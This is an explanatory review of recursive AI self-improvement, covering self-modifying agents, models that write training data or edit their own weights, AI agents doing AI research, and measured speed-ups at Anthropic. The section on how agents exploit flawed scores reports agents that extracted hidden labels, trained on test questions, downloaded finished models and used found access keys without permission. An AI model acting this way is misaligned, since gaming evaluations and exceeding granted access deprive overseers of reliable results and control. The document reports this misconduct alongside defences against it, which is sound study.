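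Social bias can also grow before ability visibly declines. *The Fairness Collapse Phenomenon* (2026) trained models repeatedly on synthetic text and measured the gender gap in how well they predicted people's occupations. The gap generally widened before MMLU scores fell significantly. It stayed roughly steady in models trained on human text.

Nearly all this evidence comes from small or open models. Cloud and colleagues found subliminal learning in commercial OpenAI models, but those models are now old, and the experiments do not establish how readily traits and faults pass between today's leading models during normal development. The risk for leading models is inferred from their shared starting points and the growing use of model-written data.

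In one well-documented case, a visible habit spread through a series of leading models. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) explains that training for a "Nerdy" personality accidentally rewarded metaphors about creatures. Mentions of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1, but the company did not find this alarming at the time. The habit spread to answers without the Nerdy personality, and many examples ended up in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.5 was already in training when OpenAI found the cause, so the company added an instruction to its coding tool to suppress the habit.

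## Systems that change their own code, training data or weights

In the methods described so far, people design the procedure and the model supplies text or weights. A few experimental systems let the model choose the change, which may mean rewriting the software around it, writing its own training examples, planning how copies of itself divide up work, or editing its weights directly. People still decide what the system should get better at, and usually how to measure progress.

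### The Gödel machine

Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, designed a program that can rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite will help. The program starts with an ordinary problem solver and a searcher for proofs. It also contains axioms that describe its hardware, its own code, the cost of each operation and what its designers know about its surroundings. A utility function defines success, typically as the expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life, T:

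u = E[ r(now) + r(now + 1) + … + r(T) ]

The searcher generates candidate rewrites together with possible proofs. The machine switches to a rewrite when the searcher finds a proof that switching now gives a higher u than keeping the current program. The rewrite may also replace the proof searcher.

This rule is strict because the value of keeping the current program includes any better rewrite the searcher might find later. For example, the machine accepts a rewrite that would make it 10% faster only if it can prove that switching now is better than continuing to search for one that might make it 50% faster. Schmidhuber shows that every accepted change is therefore the best one available, given the axioms and the machine's resources.

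The drawback is that useful changes are rarely provable. Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic cannot prove some true statements, and a real machine also has limited time to search for proofs. The machine has to ignore every improvement it cannot prove. Schmidhuber argued that people could not do much with such improvements either, but people can at least test them.

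### The Darwin Gödel Machine and its archive

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged changes by experiment instead of proof. They give the example of adding a testing tool to a coding agent. The tool may help or confuse the agent, depending on how the agent's language model was trained. Nobody can practically prove which will happen, but researchers can measure the result with a benchmark.

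The system began with one simple agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. The agent had a tool for running commands and a tool for editing files. Each iteration went as follows:

1. The program picks a parent from an archive of agents. It favours agents that score well and have few offspring, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent reads the logs of its own benchmark attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into a copy of its own code.
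3. The new agent attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more, and the best agents go on to a total of 200.
4. The agent joins the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores lower than its parent.

The first agent solved 20.0% of its tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects. After 80 iterations, the best agent solved 50.0%. It had learned to view and replace parts of a file instead of the whole file, and to make several attempts at a task and pick the best.

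A second run used Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. On the 50 tasks used during the search, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%, but on the full benchmark it rose only from 14.2% to 30.7%. Picking the best of many agents on a small set of tasks probably inflated the 38.0% score.

The archive matters because scores did not rise at every step towards the best agent. In the SWE-bench run, two of that agent's ancestors scored lower than their own parents. A version of the system that always modified its latest agent did worse, since one bad change made every later improvement harder.

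The language model's weights, the benchmark and the rules for choosing parents stayed fixed throughout. The improved software also worked with a newer model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with which the first agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the evolved one 59.5%. Other systems make more of the process editable. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) notes that two of them, Gödel Agent and Hyperagents, can also change the procedure that makes the changes.

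Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that scores higher on coding tasks is also better at modifying itself, because self-modification is a coding task. This is plausible, but coding scores measure that ability only indirectly. According to *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026), the later Huxley-Gödel Machine instead guides its search by the productivity of an agent's clade, a biological term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

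### SEAL and the writing of training examples

Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Adapting Language Models*, trained a model to write its own fine-tuning data. Their method, SEAL, calls each set of data a "self-edit". In the main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to memorise facts from short encyclopedia passages:

1. The model reads a passage and writes five different lists of implications that follow from it.
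2. The program fine-tunes a separate copy of the model on each list.
3. Each copy answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. The original model trains on the list that produced the best copy, so that it becomes more likely to write similar lists in future.

SEAL discards the fine-tuned copies of the model. The lasting change is that the model writes better training data. SEAL therefore directly trains the ability to improve a model, whereas most self-training methods improve that ability only as a side effect.

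These are the scores on the questions after fine-tuning on one passage at a time, or on 200 passages together:

| Training data | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and the untrained model's implications | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and GPT-4.1's implications | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and SEAL's implications | 47.0% | 43.8% |

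In the first column, nearly half of SEAL's gain over training on the passage alone comes from rewriting the passage, and the rest comes from learning to rewrite it well. After two rounds, training the small model on its own data worked at least as well as training it on data from the much larger GPT-4.1.

In a second experiment, Llama-3.2-1B was given a few examples of a visual puzzle and generated a self-edit that specified how to rotate or flip them to make more examples, which learning rate to use and how long to train. Its self-edits led to a correct answer 20% of the time before SEAL training and 72.5% afterwards. However, Zweiger and colleagues had selected puzzles that the model could solve with the right settings, and used only eight for the final test.

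SEAL's fine-tuning method is fixed, and people supply the passages, questions and correct answers. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) points out that a self-edit could in principle be any program that changes the system, but SEAL limits it to data and training settings. SEAL is also slow, because testing one self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds. A round with 50 passages and five self-edits per passage would take two to three hours if the edits were tested one at a time. When Zweiger and colleagues kept the fine-tuned weights and added more passages one after another, the model gradually forgot the earlier ones.

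### Searching for a workflow, then training on it

The Darwin Gödel Machine changes software but not weights, and SEAL does the reverse. MASS, the method in *Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026), alternates between changing software and changing weights. It uses one model to do the work, judge the results and plan how to organise the work. The tasks are open-ended research projects with no answer key, such as testing a trading strategy and writing a report.

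A workflow is a written plan for a team of copies of the model. It gives each copy a role and instructions, states what it must report back, and sets the order in which a coordinating copy calls on the others. One cycle has two stages:

1. **Search.** For each task, the model proposes a workflow, copies of the model carry it out, and the model compares the result with the best so far. It keeps the better workflow and uses its own criticism to propose the next one.
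2. **Training.** The team repeats each task 18 times with the best workflow. The model ranks the results in pairs, and the program fine-tunes it on the records of the top 15 runs. The program removes the workflow from the coordinator's prompt in these records, so the model has to learn to organise the work without being told how.

The retrained model then takes over all three roles for the next cycle. Lee and colleagues ran two cycles on Qwen3.6-27B with eight training tasks in finance, pharmacy and robotics. The tasks, the agent software and the training recipe stayed essentially the same. Two outside models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, compared the finished work but were not used in the training.

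Training on completed work also improved the model's other two roles, judging and planning. Its verdicts agreed with the outside judges 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two. To test planning separately, Lee and colleagues had the original model carry out workflows that the first successor had found. These beat the original model's own workflows in 64% of comparisons. This is some of the clearest evidence that a successor can be better at finding improvements as well as at doing the tasks.

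Planning also seems to limit the speed of the search. Using GPT-5.5 only as the judge helped less than using it as both judge and planner, which led to successful workflows much sooner. The original model was slow, but within 20 attempts it found workflows that beat its ordinary work in every outside judgment on 11 of 12 tasks.

As with sharpening, much of what the model learned was to do by default what it could already do when instructed. In 110 runs without a workflow, the original model successfully delegated work to a copy of itself in one run, the first successor in 48 and the second in 87. The first successor's work beat the original's in 62.4% of comparisons when neither had instructions to form a team, but in only 53.5% when both did.

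### Editing the weights directly

All these systems either leave the weights unchanged or change them by ordinary training. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, Fan, He and colleagues (2026) instead had Qwen3.5-27B choose new values for its own weights by writing short programs. The software blocked gradients, the calculations used in ordinary training to determine whether to raise or lower each weight.

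At the start of a session, the model receives its graded answers to 256 mathematics problems. It can read and change a copy of its weights, run code up to 200 times, and run the copy up to 20 times to test it or inspect its activations. In a paired test, the edited and unedited versions answer the same problems with the same random seeds. At the end, the model submits or withdraws its edit.

In one session, 80.5% of the model's answers had run out of tokens, but 96% of the finished ones were right. The model concluded that it was failing to stop, not failing to reason. It compared its activations on 20 finished and 20 unfinished answers and found the direction u in which they differed. After several failed edits to late layers, it weakened this direction by 5% in two tables of weights in layer 8:

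W_new = W − 0.05 · u · uᵀ · W

For example, if a layer's output is (3, 4) and u points along the first axis, the edit changes the output to (2.85, 4). On 490 new problems with eight answers each, accuracy rose from 57.2% to 58.3%.

Fan and colleagues then ran eight sessions with an extra check. The software tested the final edit on reserved problems before the model decided whether to submit it. In five sessions, the model chose not to submit the edit. The edits from the other three raised accuracy by 0.5, 4.0 and 6.6 points, though the smallest gain was not statistically significant. The best edit added 0.5 to one kind of setting in all 48 layers of a certain type. According to the model, this makes those layers forget earlier text faster, so long reasoning gets stuck less often.

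The share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6% to 26.1% with this edit, so most of the gain probably came from finishing more answers. All the tests on new problems used a limit of 16,384 tokens. After self-distillation, Kaur and colleagues' models did better under low token limits but worse under high ones, and the same could be true here.

### Repairing a damaged copy

An edit can fail because the model chose a bad one or because no simple edit would help. To tell these causes apart, Fan and colleagues created a fault that they knew was repairable. In a copy of the model, they overwrote eight rows of one table in layer 30 with strong random noise, which reduced the copy's accuracy to zero. They gave the undamaged model the task of repairing the copy and told it only that some values were corrupt.

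The 27B model compared the largest weight in each table with the typical one. The ratio was 1,397 in the damaged table and no higher than 163 in the others it checked. The model then limited every weight in the damaged table, and in 19 undamaged ones, to 15 times the typical size. The copy's accuracy rose from 0% to 33.0%, compared with 58.5% for the undamaged model. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged table, accuracy reached 55.0%, so the model had found the fault but lost much of the benefit by changing undamaged tables as well. The repair also raised accuracy on image tasks from 7.3% to 70.2%, compared with 84.3% for the undamaged model.

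Smaller models in the same family failed at both tasks. When asked to improve themselves, they went wrong in different ways:

- **2 billion weights.** Nine in ten of its programs crashed, and it made no edit. At one point it described itself as a text model without weights that it could change.
- **4 billion weights.** It tried guesses such as adding random noise. In all 17 of its paired tests the edited version solved nothing, yet it kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end.
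- **9 billion weights.** It tested its edits only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal any harm. The edit it submitted cut its accuracy from 47.5% to zero.

The 27B model succeeded mainly because it ran useful experiments and acted on the results. But the evidence on the effect of model size is limited, because each smaller model had only one complete session per task. The 27B model withdrew its edit in its own session under the same conditions. Its successful edits came from sessions with a lower token limit, which allowed more tests. The smaller models had no such sessions. People also supplied the problems, the correct answers, a ready-made function for weakening a direction, and advice to look at unfinished answers first.

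### Whether the second cycle gains as much as the first

The most direct test of recursion is to repeat a cycle with the same effort and compare the gains. MASS comes closest to a fair test because its second cycle followed nearly the same procedure as the first. On three research tasks kept out of training, the first successor beat the original model in 53.9% of comparisons, and the second successor beat the first in 60.8%. The second gain was therefore larger, as expected if improvements compound.

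However, the first figure rests on 30 pairs of results, so its standard error could be as high as nine points, more than the difference between the two figures. The first successor also lost narrowly on two of the three tasks and owed its overall lead to the robotics task. Public benchmarks give a broader picture:

| Benchmark | Original | After one cycle | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific data analysis (ScienceAgentBench) | 28.8% | 30.4% | 31.7% |
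| Machine learning papers (MLR-Bench, out of 10) | 1.58 | 1.80 | 2.40 |
| Research reports (AstaBench) | 5.3% | 5.5% | 6.7% |
| Data-modelling contests (DSBench, 1 = best human) | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.482 |
| Command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.0) | 37.5% | 35.3% | 35.2% |
| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 62.6% | 61.8% | 61.1% |

Scores rose more in the second cycle than in the first on three of the four research benchmarks (the first four rows), though some of these differences are smaller than the variation between repeated trials. Both coding scores fell slightly. Lee and colleagues emphasise efficiency instead. On the research benchmarks, the second successor's score per output token was 1.2 to 1.6 times the original model's.

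The largest improvement was in writing machine learning papers, and it came from finishing more of them. The original model delivered 31 of 60 papers, the first successor 36 and the second 50, and a missing paper scores zero. The average score of the delivered papers fell slightly, from 3.07 to 3.00 and then 2.88, although this may be because the later models also finished harder projects.

The other systems provide weaker tests. After two rounds, SEAL generated more useful training data than GPT-4.1 did, but Zweiger and colleagues found diminishing returns after that. The Darwin Gödel Machine's 80 iterations branch out from an archive, so they do not form a series of equal cycles. Its best evidence comes from a control in which the first agent made all the changes. The control improved at first and then levelled off, while the full system kept improving, which suggests that later agents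 were better at making changes. This comparison doesn't establish that their gains grew, and Zhang and colleagues leave open whether a longer run would have continued to improve.

Nobody has yet run a second cycle of direct weight editing, so it is unknown whether an improved model would be a better editor or whether a second edit would add to the first. All eight of Fan and colleagues' sessions started from the original weights, which makes the three submitted edits separate attempts. They report that accuracy only rose over the sessions, but three unrelated results have a one in six chance of being in rising order.

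MASS is therefore the main exception to a pattern of shrinking gains, which also appeared in Nvidia's two rounds of distillation and in repeated merging with WARP. A third cycle would be a much harder test, because several of the measures that improved are close to their limits. The model's agreement with outside judges rose by 18 points in the first cycle and 2 in the second, and it cannot exceed 100%. The second successor delivered 14 more papers than the first, leaving only 10 missing.

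## How well AI agents carry out AI research

A model can also improve its successors without changing itself, by doing AI research. An agent built on the model edits the code or data used to train another model, and developers keep the changes that work. In most experiments so far, people chose the goal and the measure of success in advance.

### Karpathy's autoresearch

In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, left a coding agent running for two days to improve the training of a small language model. His program, autoresearch, repeats a short loop:

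1. The agent reads the training code and proposes a change, such as a different learning rate or number of layers.
2. It edits the code and trains a model for five minutes.
3. It reads the validation loss, which measures how badly the new model predicts text that it did not train on.
4. If the loss fell, the agent keeps the change. Otherwise it restores the old code and tries something else.

Fortune (2026) reported that the agent made about 700 attempts and found 20 changes that helped. Some corrected oversights, such as an attention setting that Karpathy had forgotten to tune.

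Karpathy then applied all 20 changes to a larger model and measured its "time to GPT-2". The project's *Leaderboard* page defines this as the time eight H100 GPUs need to train a model that beats GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, on a combined score from 22 tests. According to VentureBeat, the time fell from 2.02 to 1.80 hours, or 11%. Testing on a larger model matters because a few of 700 changes will lower the loss by luck, and the loop keeps those too, but they are unlikely to speed up a different model.

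The agent's 20 changes together cut training time by 11%, less than half the reduction from an earlier change of dataset. Karpathy's *nanochat* (2025), the training code that the agent was improving, lists the earlier records. In the five weeks before autoresearch, contributors cut the time from 3.04 to 2.02 hours, mostly by switching to a different dataset, which alone cut it by 27%. The agent could not have made that switch because it may edit only the training file, and the data preparation is in another file.

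### AlphaEvolve's savings at Google

Google had already used a similar loop in its own operations. AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has Gemini models write variations on a program, scores each one automatically and builds on the best. Google said a scheduling rule found this way recovers 0.7% of its worldwide computing resources. AlphaEvolve also found a 23% faster way to do one calculation used in training Gemini, which shortened Gemini's training by 1%.

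AlphaEvolve's speed-up of one calculation cut Gemini's training time by only about 1%, much less than the speed-up itself, because the calculation took only about 5% of that time. Gemini models power AlphaEvolve, so this is a case of a model helping to train its successors, but the effect is small. If each of ten successors cut training time by another 1%, the total reduction would be about 10%.

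### Making a small training program faster

Anthropic tests every new Claude model by giving it the same code for training a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while passing fixed correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times as fast on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. Anthropic estimates that a skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make the code 4 times as fast.

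The 52-fold speedup depends heavily on how much waste the starting code contains, as Anthropic points out, so it doesn't mean that Anthropic can train its models 52 times as fast. Autoresearch sped up nanochat's training by a factor of only 1.12, after nanochat's contributors had already spent weeks making the code faster. The comparison between models is more informative because they all started from the same code. In under a year, their results went from slightly below the human level to far above it.

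### Scale's RSI Bench

RSI Bench tests a wider range of research work. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026) describes 45 tasks in ten areas, including choosing training data, designing model architectures and building better tests. About 60 researchers helped write the tasks for Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI developers. An agent gets a working baseline and up to 12 hours on an H100 GPU. It can experiment freely and check its progress with a validation script, but its final score comes from a hidden test.

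The score is the share of the gap between the baseline and a perfect result that the agent closes:

score = 100 × (agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

Results worse than the baseline get a negative score, and invalid submissions get zero. Each of the 13 models made three attempts at every task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, closing 29.7% of the gap on average, followed by Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. On pretraining tasks, no model averaged more than 6.2%.

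These percentages are easy to misread. 凤凰网's *AI模型要实现自我改进？* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes 29.7% as an improvement of about a third over the baseline, but the improvement could be much larger or smaller. The first row of this table is Yi and Gosai's own example, and the other two apply their formula to other numbers:

| Case | Baseline | Agent's result | Best possible | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
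| Share of problems solved | 11% | 74% | 100% | 71 |
| The same task at GPT-6.2 Astra's average score | 11% | 37% | 100% | 29.7 |
| Loss in an overnight run of autoresearch | 0.9979 | 0.9697 | 0 | 2.8 |

In the second row, the agent more than triples the baseline. The third row uses an earlier run in which Karpathy's agent carried out 126 experiments. The score is tiny because "perfect" means a loss of zero, which would require a language model to predict every next word with certainty. Yi and Gosai acknowledge that the best possible result isn't always achievable. A score of 6 could therefore be respectable on pretraining tasks that use loss as the measure.

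The announcement also gives no score for human researchers working under the same limits, so 29.7% does not mean that the agent can do 30% of a researcher's job. The score does show that agents have a lot of room to improve on well-defined problems. Yi and Gosai say agents often stop early, test the wrong ideas or take shortcuts. But progress is fast. GPT-6 Astra, released about a month before GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 24.9%.

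The best agents look much stronger when measured against human work. *Singularity-Bench* (2026) tests agents on six tasks in which they build parts of an AI system from start to finish. Claude Opus 5.5, which closed only 25% to 26% of the gap on RSI Bench, matched or beat the human-built reference on all six. It scored 1.25 on the benchmark's overall index, while the other ten agents averaged 0.60. Six of the eleven agents scored zero on the task of running a model efficiently. The tasks are smaller than those of a real AI developer, and even the best raw scores left considerable room for improvement.

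### Post-training a model from scratch

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on a whole stage of model development. Each agent gets a pretrained model with up to 4 billion weights, one H100 GPU for ten hours, internet access and a target benchmark. It has to find or make its own training data and write all the training code. It may not train on the test questions or substitute another model.

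In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to teach Google's Gemma-3-4B to write Python functions. It collected 203,178 training examples, but the training hit a time limit after nearly six hours with only 38% done. The agent cut the set to 20,000 examples, finished training and fixed a missing file, and Gemma's score rose from zero to 28.7%. With 48 minutes left, the agent trained again on 30,000 examples and raised the score to 37.3%. The agent's use of Claude cost $4.62.

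Across four models and seven benchmarks, the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 23.2%. The untrained models averaged 7.5%, and the developers' own post-trained versions averaged 51.1%. The average gives more weight to benchmarks where the developers' training raised scores only a little, so competition mathematics counts about three times as much as calling software tools.

Much of the agents' gain may come from teaching the models to answer in the right format. The untrained models already averaged 18.1% when the researchers showed them a few worked examples. Agents still beat the developers' versions in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max raised Gemma-3-4B to 89% on tool calling, compared with 67% for Google's version. But the agent had to improve only that skill, while Google was training a general assistant.

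Newer agents have narrowed the gap. *TrainExplorer* (2026), from November, reports results for one of the four models, Alibaba's Qwen3-4B, so its averages are not comparable with the 23.2%:

| Benchmark | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Alibaba's version |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calling | 93.5% | 84.0% |
| School mathematics | 75.0% | 82.2% |
| Python functions | 56.1% | 70.1% |
| Graduate-level science | 30.5% | 33.3% |
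| Health advice | 27.5% | 29.6% |
| Competition mathematics | 15.0% | 26.7% |
| Creative writing | 13.6% | 49.2% |
| Weighted average | 36.5% | 44.8% |

The agent came close to Alibaba or beat it on several tests with clear answers. It was furthest behind on creative writing, where another model judges the quality.

Improving a model that has already been through post-training is harder. In *RSIBench-Data* (2026), an agent running on the Chinese model Kimi K2.6 created training data for a model from the same family and tested the results on 100 software tasks. Over seven attempts, the trained model's score rose from 8% to 21%, but the model had scored 33% before this training. The agent then trained the original model on a single 39-token example, which barely changed its weights. This version scored 22%, and the agent submitted it. Since it was almost identical to the original but scored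 11 points lower, something other than bad data, such as the test set-up or chance, may explain part of the gap.

### Nine agents and a problem in AI safety

Anthropic's most ambitious published test gave agents a research problem without a known solution. They had to find a way to train a strong model when its only teacher is a weaker model that makes mistakes. People may one day face a similar problem when supervising AI systems more capable than themselves. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, used a teacher with 0.5 billion weights and a student with 4 billion. The student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

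The measure was the share of the performance gap that a method recovers. If the weak teacher is right 60% of the time, and the student would be right 80% of the time after training on correct labels, then a student that reaches 70% has recovered half the gap.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and recovered 23%. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings on a forum, and recovered 97%. The copies used 800 hours in total and cost about $18,000. One of their better methods estimates how often the teacher is wrong on different kinds of examples, combines this with the student's predictions to correct the labels, and retrains the student on the corrected labels.

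The agents could check their scores without limit, which probably inflated the 97% somewhat. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that on new kinds of data, the agents' best method recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding, about double the human result. Their second-best method recovered 75% in mathematics but made coding performance worse.

Wen and colleagues tried only the label-correcting method at full scale. It had recovered 78% of the gap on the small models, but when they used it to train Claude Sonnet 4, the model's score rose by half a point, which is within the noise. The method depends on the student model having a useful signal about which answer is better, and on Anthropic's production data that signal was too weak to correct many labels. The researchers suspect that a better way of eliciting it would help.

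Besides choosing the problem, people gave each agent a different, deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and made much less progress, although they still recovered almost three times as much of the gap as the two researchers had. A fixed workflow made the agents perform worse because it pushed them into full experiments before testing ideas on a small scale.

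### Choosing the next step

A third Anthropic test concerns judgement in the middle of a project. The company found 129 moments in its researchers' sessions with Claude when the researcher had taken an unhelpful detour. It showed various models the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session turned out, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51% of these comparisons, and Mythos Preview won 64% in April 2026.

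Anthropic picked moments when the human choice was poor, so the 64% doesn't mean that the model has better judgement than its researchers. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If both rates hold generally, a model would beat the researcher more than half the time only if poor choices made up more than about two thirds of all decisions. The rise from 51% to 64% is better evidence of progress, though with 129 cases each figure has a standard error of about four points.

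### How agents exploit flawed scores

An agent seeking a higher score may find a way to raise it without doing the research. Wen and colleagues' agents did this in several ways the researchers had not predicted. In mathematics, one agent found that the most common answer to a problem was usually right, so it ignored the weak teacher and told the student to pick that answer. Others tried many random seeds and kept the model that happened to score best, or worked out hidden labels by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the score rose. Anthropic detected and disqualified such entries.

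Limiting the number of score checks did not solve the problem. The agents just planned their checks more carefully, unless the limit was extremely tight, at around ten checks over hundreds of hours.

Other projects have had similar problems. In PostTrainBench, some agents trained models on the test questions or downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Some found access keys and used them without permission to generate data. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a personal overview of the field, describes an agent that had to build a program to solve a set of problems. The agent built one designed to fail with error messages that contained the answers.

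The usual defences are to keep the scoring system where the agent can't reach it and to test the finished method on new data. Scale also had agents attack each RSI Bench task before accepting it, and treated every successful exploit as a defect to fix. New data doesn't expose every shortcut, though. Wen and colleagues found some that also worked on harder problems of the same kind, so they recommend testing on entirely different datasets.

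### Fixed goals and open research

Agents do best when experiments are quick and the score measures what the researchers want. Each Autoresearch experiment takes five minutes, and the weak-supervision agents could train a model in less than two hours, so agents in both projects could try hundreds of ideas. Anthropic suggests that this volume may make up for a lack of "research taste", the sense of which ideas are worth trying. By contrast, one badly planned training session took up more than half of Opus 4.5's ten-hour post-training run.

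Running many experiments helps much less with the largest models. A full pretraining run can take months, so developers have to use small experiments to decide which changes to include, and a method that improves a small model may not improve a large one. The failed trial on Claude Sonnet 4 is one example, although one trial isn't enough to tell how common such failures are.

Open research also requires deciding what to measure. *EvalResearchBench* (2026) asked agents to design short tests that rank AI models in the same order as much longer ones. The best tests put about 75% of pairs in the right order. Guessing would get 50%, and the highest possible score was 91% because the long tests disagreed with each other. Some of the agents' tests cut answers short or let a few questions decide the result. An agent that used such a test to guide its research could spend a long time improving the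 wrong thing.

Anthropic argues that weak judgement may not hold agents back much, because AI advances less through brilliant ideas than through scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it, which agents already do well. Results from RSI Bench only partly support this argument. All the benchmark's tasks involve improving something that already works, and agents made real progress on infrastructure and post-training but very little on pretraining. The way the benchmark scores loss may account for some of that difference.

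## Speed-ups measured inside AI companies

Tests of agents cover single research tasks, but the effect on successor models depends on how much faster a whole company improves its models. Code counts and staff surveys give only a rough idea of that speed-up. The strongest public evidence so far is an outside assessment from November 2026, which measured how quickly Anthropic's models were improving.

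### More code per engineer

By May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, up from a few per cent before the company launched its coding agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. In August, Anthropic described the share as a "large majority", according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). This share does not measure speed, because engineers who dictated every line to a model would reach 100% without getting more done.

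The eightfold rise in code merged per engineer is more informative, though Anthropic calls it "almost certainly an overstatement" of the productivity gain because the measure counts lines regardless of quality. Kwa (2026) estimated what the rise implies for research. Kwa works at METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit that tests leading AI models, but the estimate is Kwa's own and some colleagues disagree with it.

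Kwa divides a researcher's work into code and everything else, such as thinking, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. Suppose a share β of the researcher's time used to go into coding. If code output rises by a factor of M and everything else stays the same, then in the simplest model

research output per person = M^β

With half the time spent on coding, eight times as much code gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times as much research.

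This model assumes that extra code can partly make up for a shortage of other work. Kwa also tried stronger and weaker versions of that assumption, and the answer hardly changed:

| How code and other work combine | Coding speed-up that would produce 8 times the code | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each is of little use without the other | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
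| Simplest model | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Each can largely replace the other | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

In the top row, coding has become so fast that researchers spend most of their time on other work. In the bottom row, they spend nearly all their time coding, so a much smaller speed-up is enough to produce the extra code. If AI speeds up routine code more than critical code, the estimate drops to between 2.3 and 2.7.

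A more serious doubt is whether each line of code still accomplishes as much as it used to. In an earlier METR trial, developers with AI tools wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines per task (plausible range 1.2 to 2.6). If Anthropic's code is padded to the same degree, the eightfold increase becomes about 4.4-fold, and Kwa's estimate falls to around two. Kwa thinks padding explains little of the recent growth, because output per person rose from 2.5 times the old level in late 2025 to 8 times in the second quarter of 2026, and AI was already writing most of the code at the start of that period.

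Some of the extra code also does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years for the same work. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic did not save four years of labor, because it would probably never have assigned anyone to the job.

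Allowing for all this, Kwa's central estimate is that coding agents make a researcher at Anthropic about 2.5 times as productive. Research as a whole speeds up less because it also depends on computing power. By one formula Kwa cites, making researchers 2.8 times as productive would make research about 1.8 times as fast.

### Why staff estimates mislead

In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 people on its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without any AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. The median answer was four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower but finds the general claim plausible.

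According to Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the 4x answer, taken literally, means that AI is as useful as having all technical employees do everything at four times the normal speed, including thinking and meetings. The article describes this as very unlikely.

METR's own survey of technical workers (METR, 2026) produced lower numbers. METR asked about both speed and value, and expected people to overstate their gains if they reported only speed. The median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on the question. With one wording, respondents reported producing 1.3 times as much value in March 2025 and 2 times as much in March 2026, and predicted 2.5 times as much for March 2027.

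The best-known reason to distrust such answers is a trial that METR ran between February and June 2025. Experienced open-source developers could use AI on some tasks, chosen at random, but not on others. With AI, they took about 20% longer, yet they thought it had made them about 20% faster. The result is weak evidence about current tools, which are far more capable, but it shows that people can be wrong even about whether AI speeds them up or slows them down.

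METR started a new experiment in August 2025 with more developers and newer tools. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026), in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*, explain why they do not trust its results. More developers refused to take part because they did not want to work without AI, which probably left out many of those who benefit most. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who joined. Some developers ran several agents at once, so the time they spent on each task was hard to measure.

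These problems also affect companies' safety claims. Anthropic used a staff survey as evidence in its February 2026 risk report, which covered the danger of AI speeding up AI research. METR (2026) reviewed the report in May and found that it did not adequately support its conclusion. The reviewers thought the survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size and how it framed its questions.

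### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

Measuring the models avoids having to ask people how productive they feel. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff examined the rate of progress at Anthropic. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The data included scores for unreleased models, which METR did not test itself.

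Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but said that 1.3 or 3 times the old rate would not surprise them. Some specialists had expected a smaller speed-up. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

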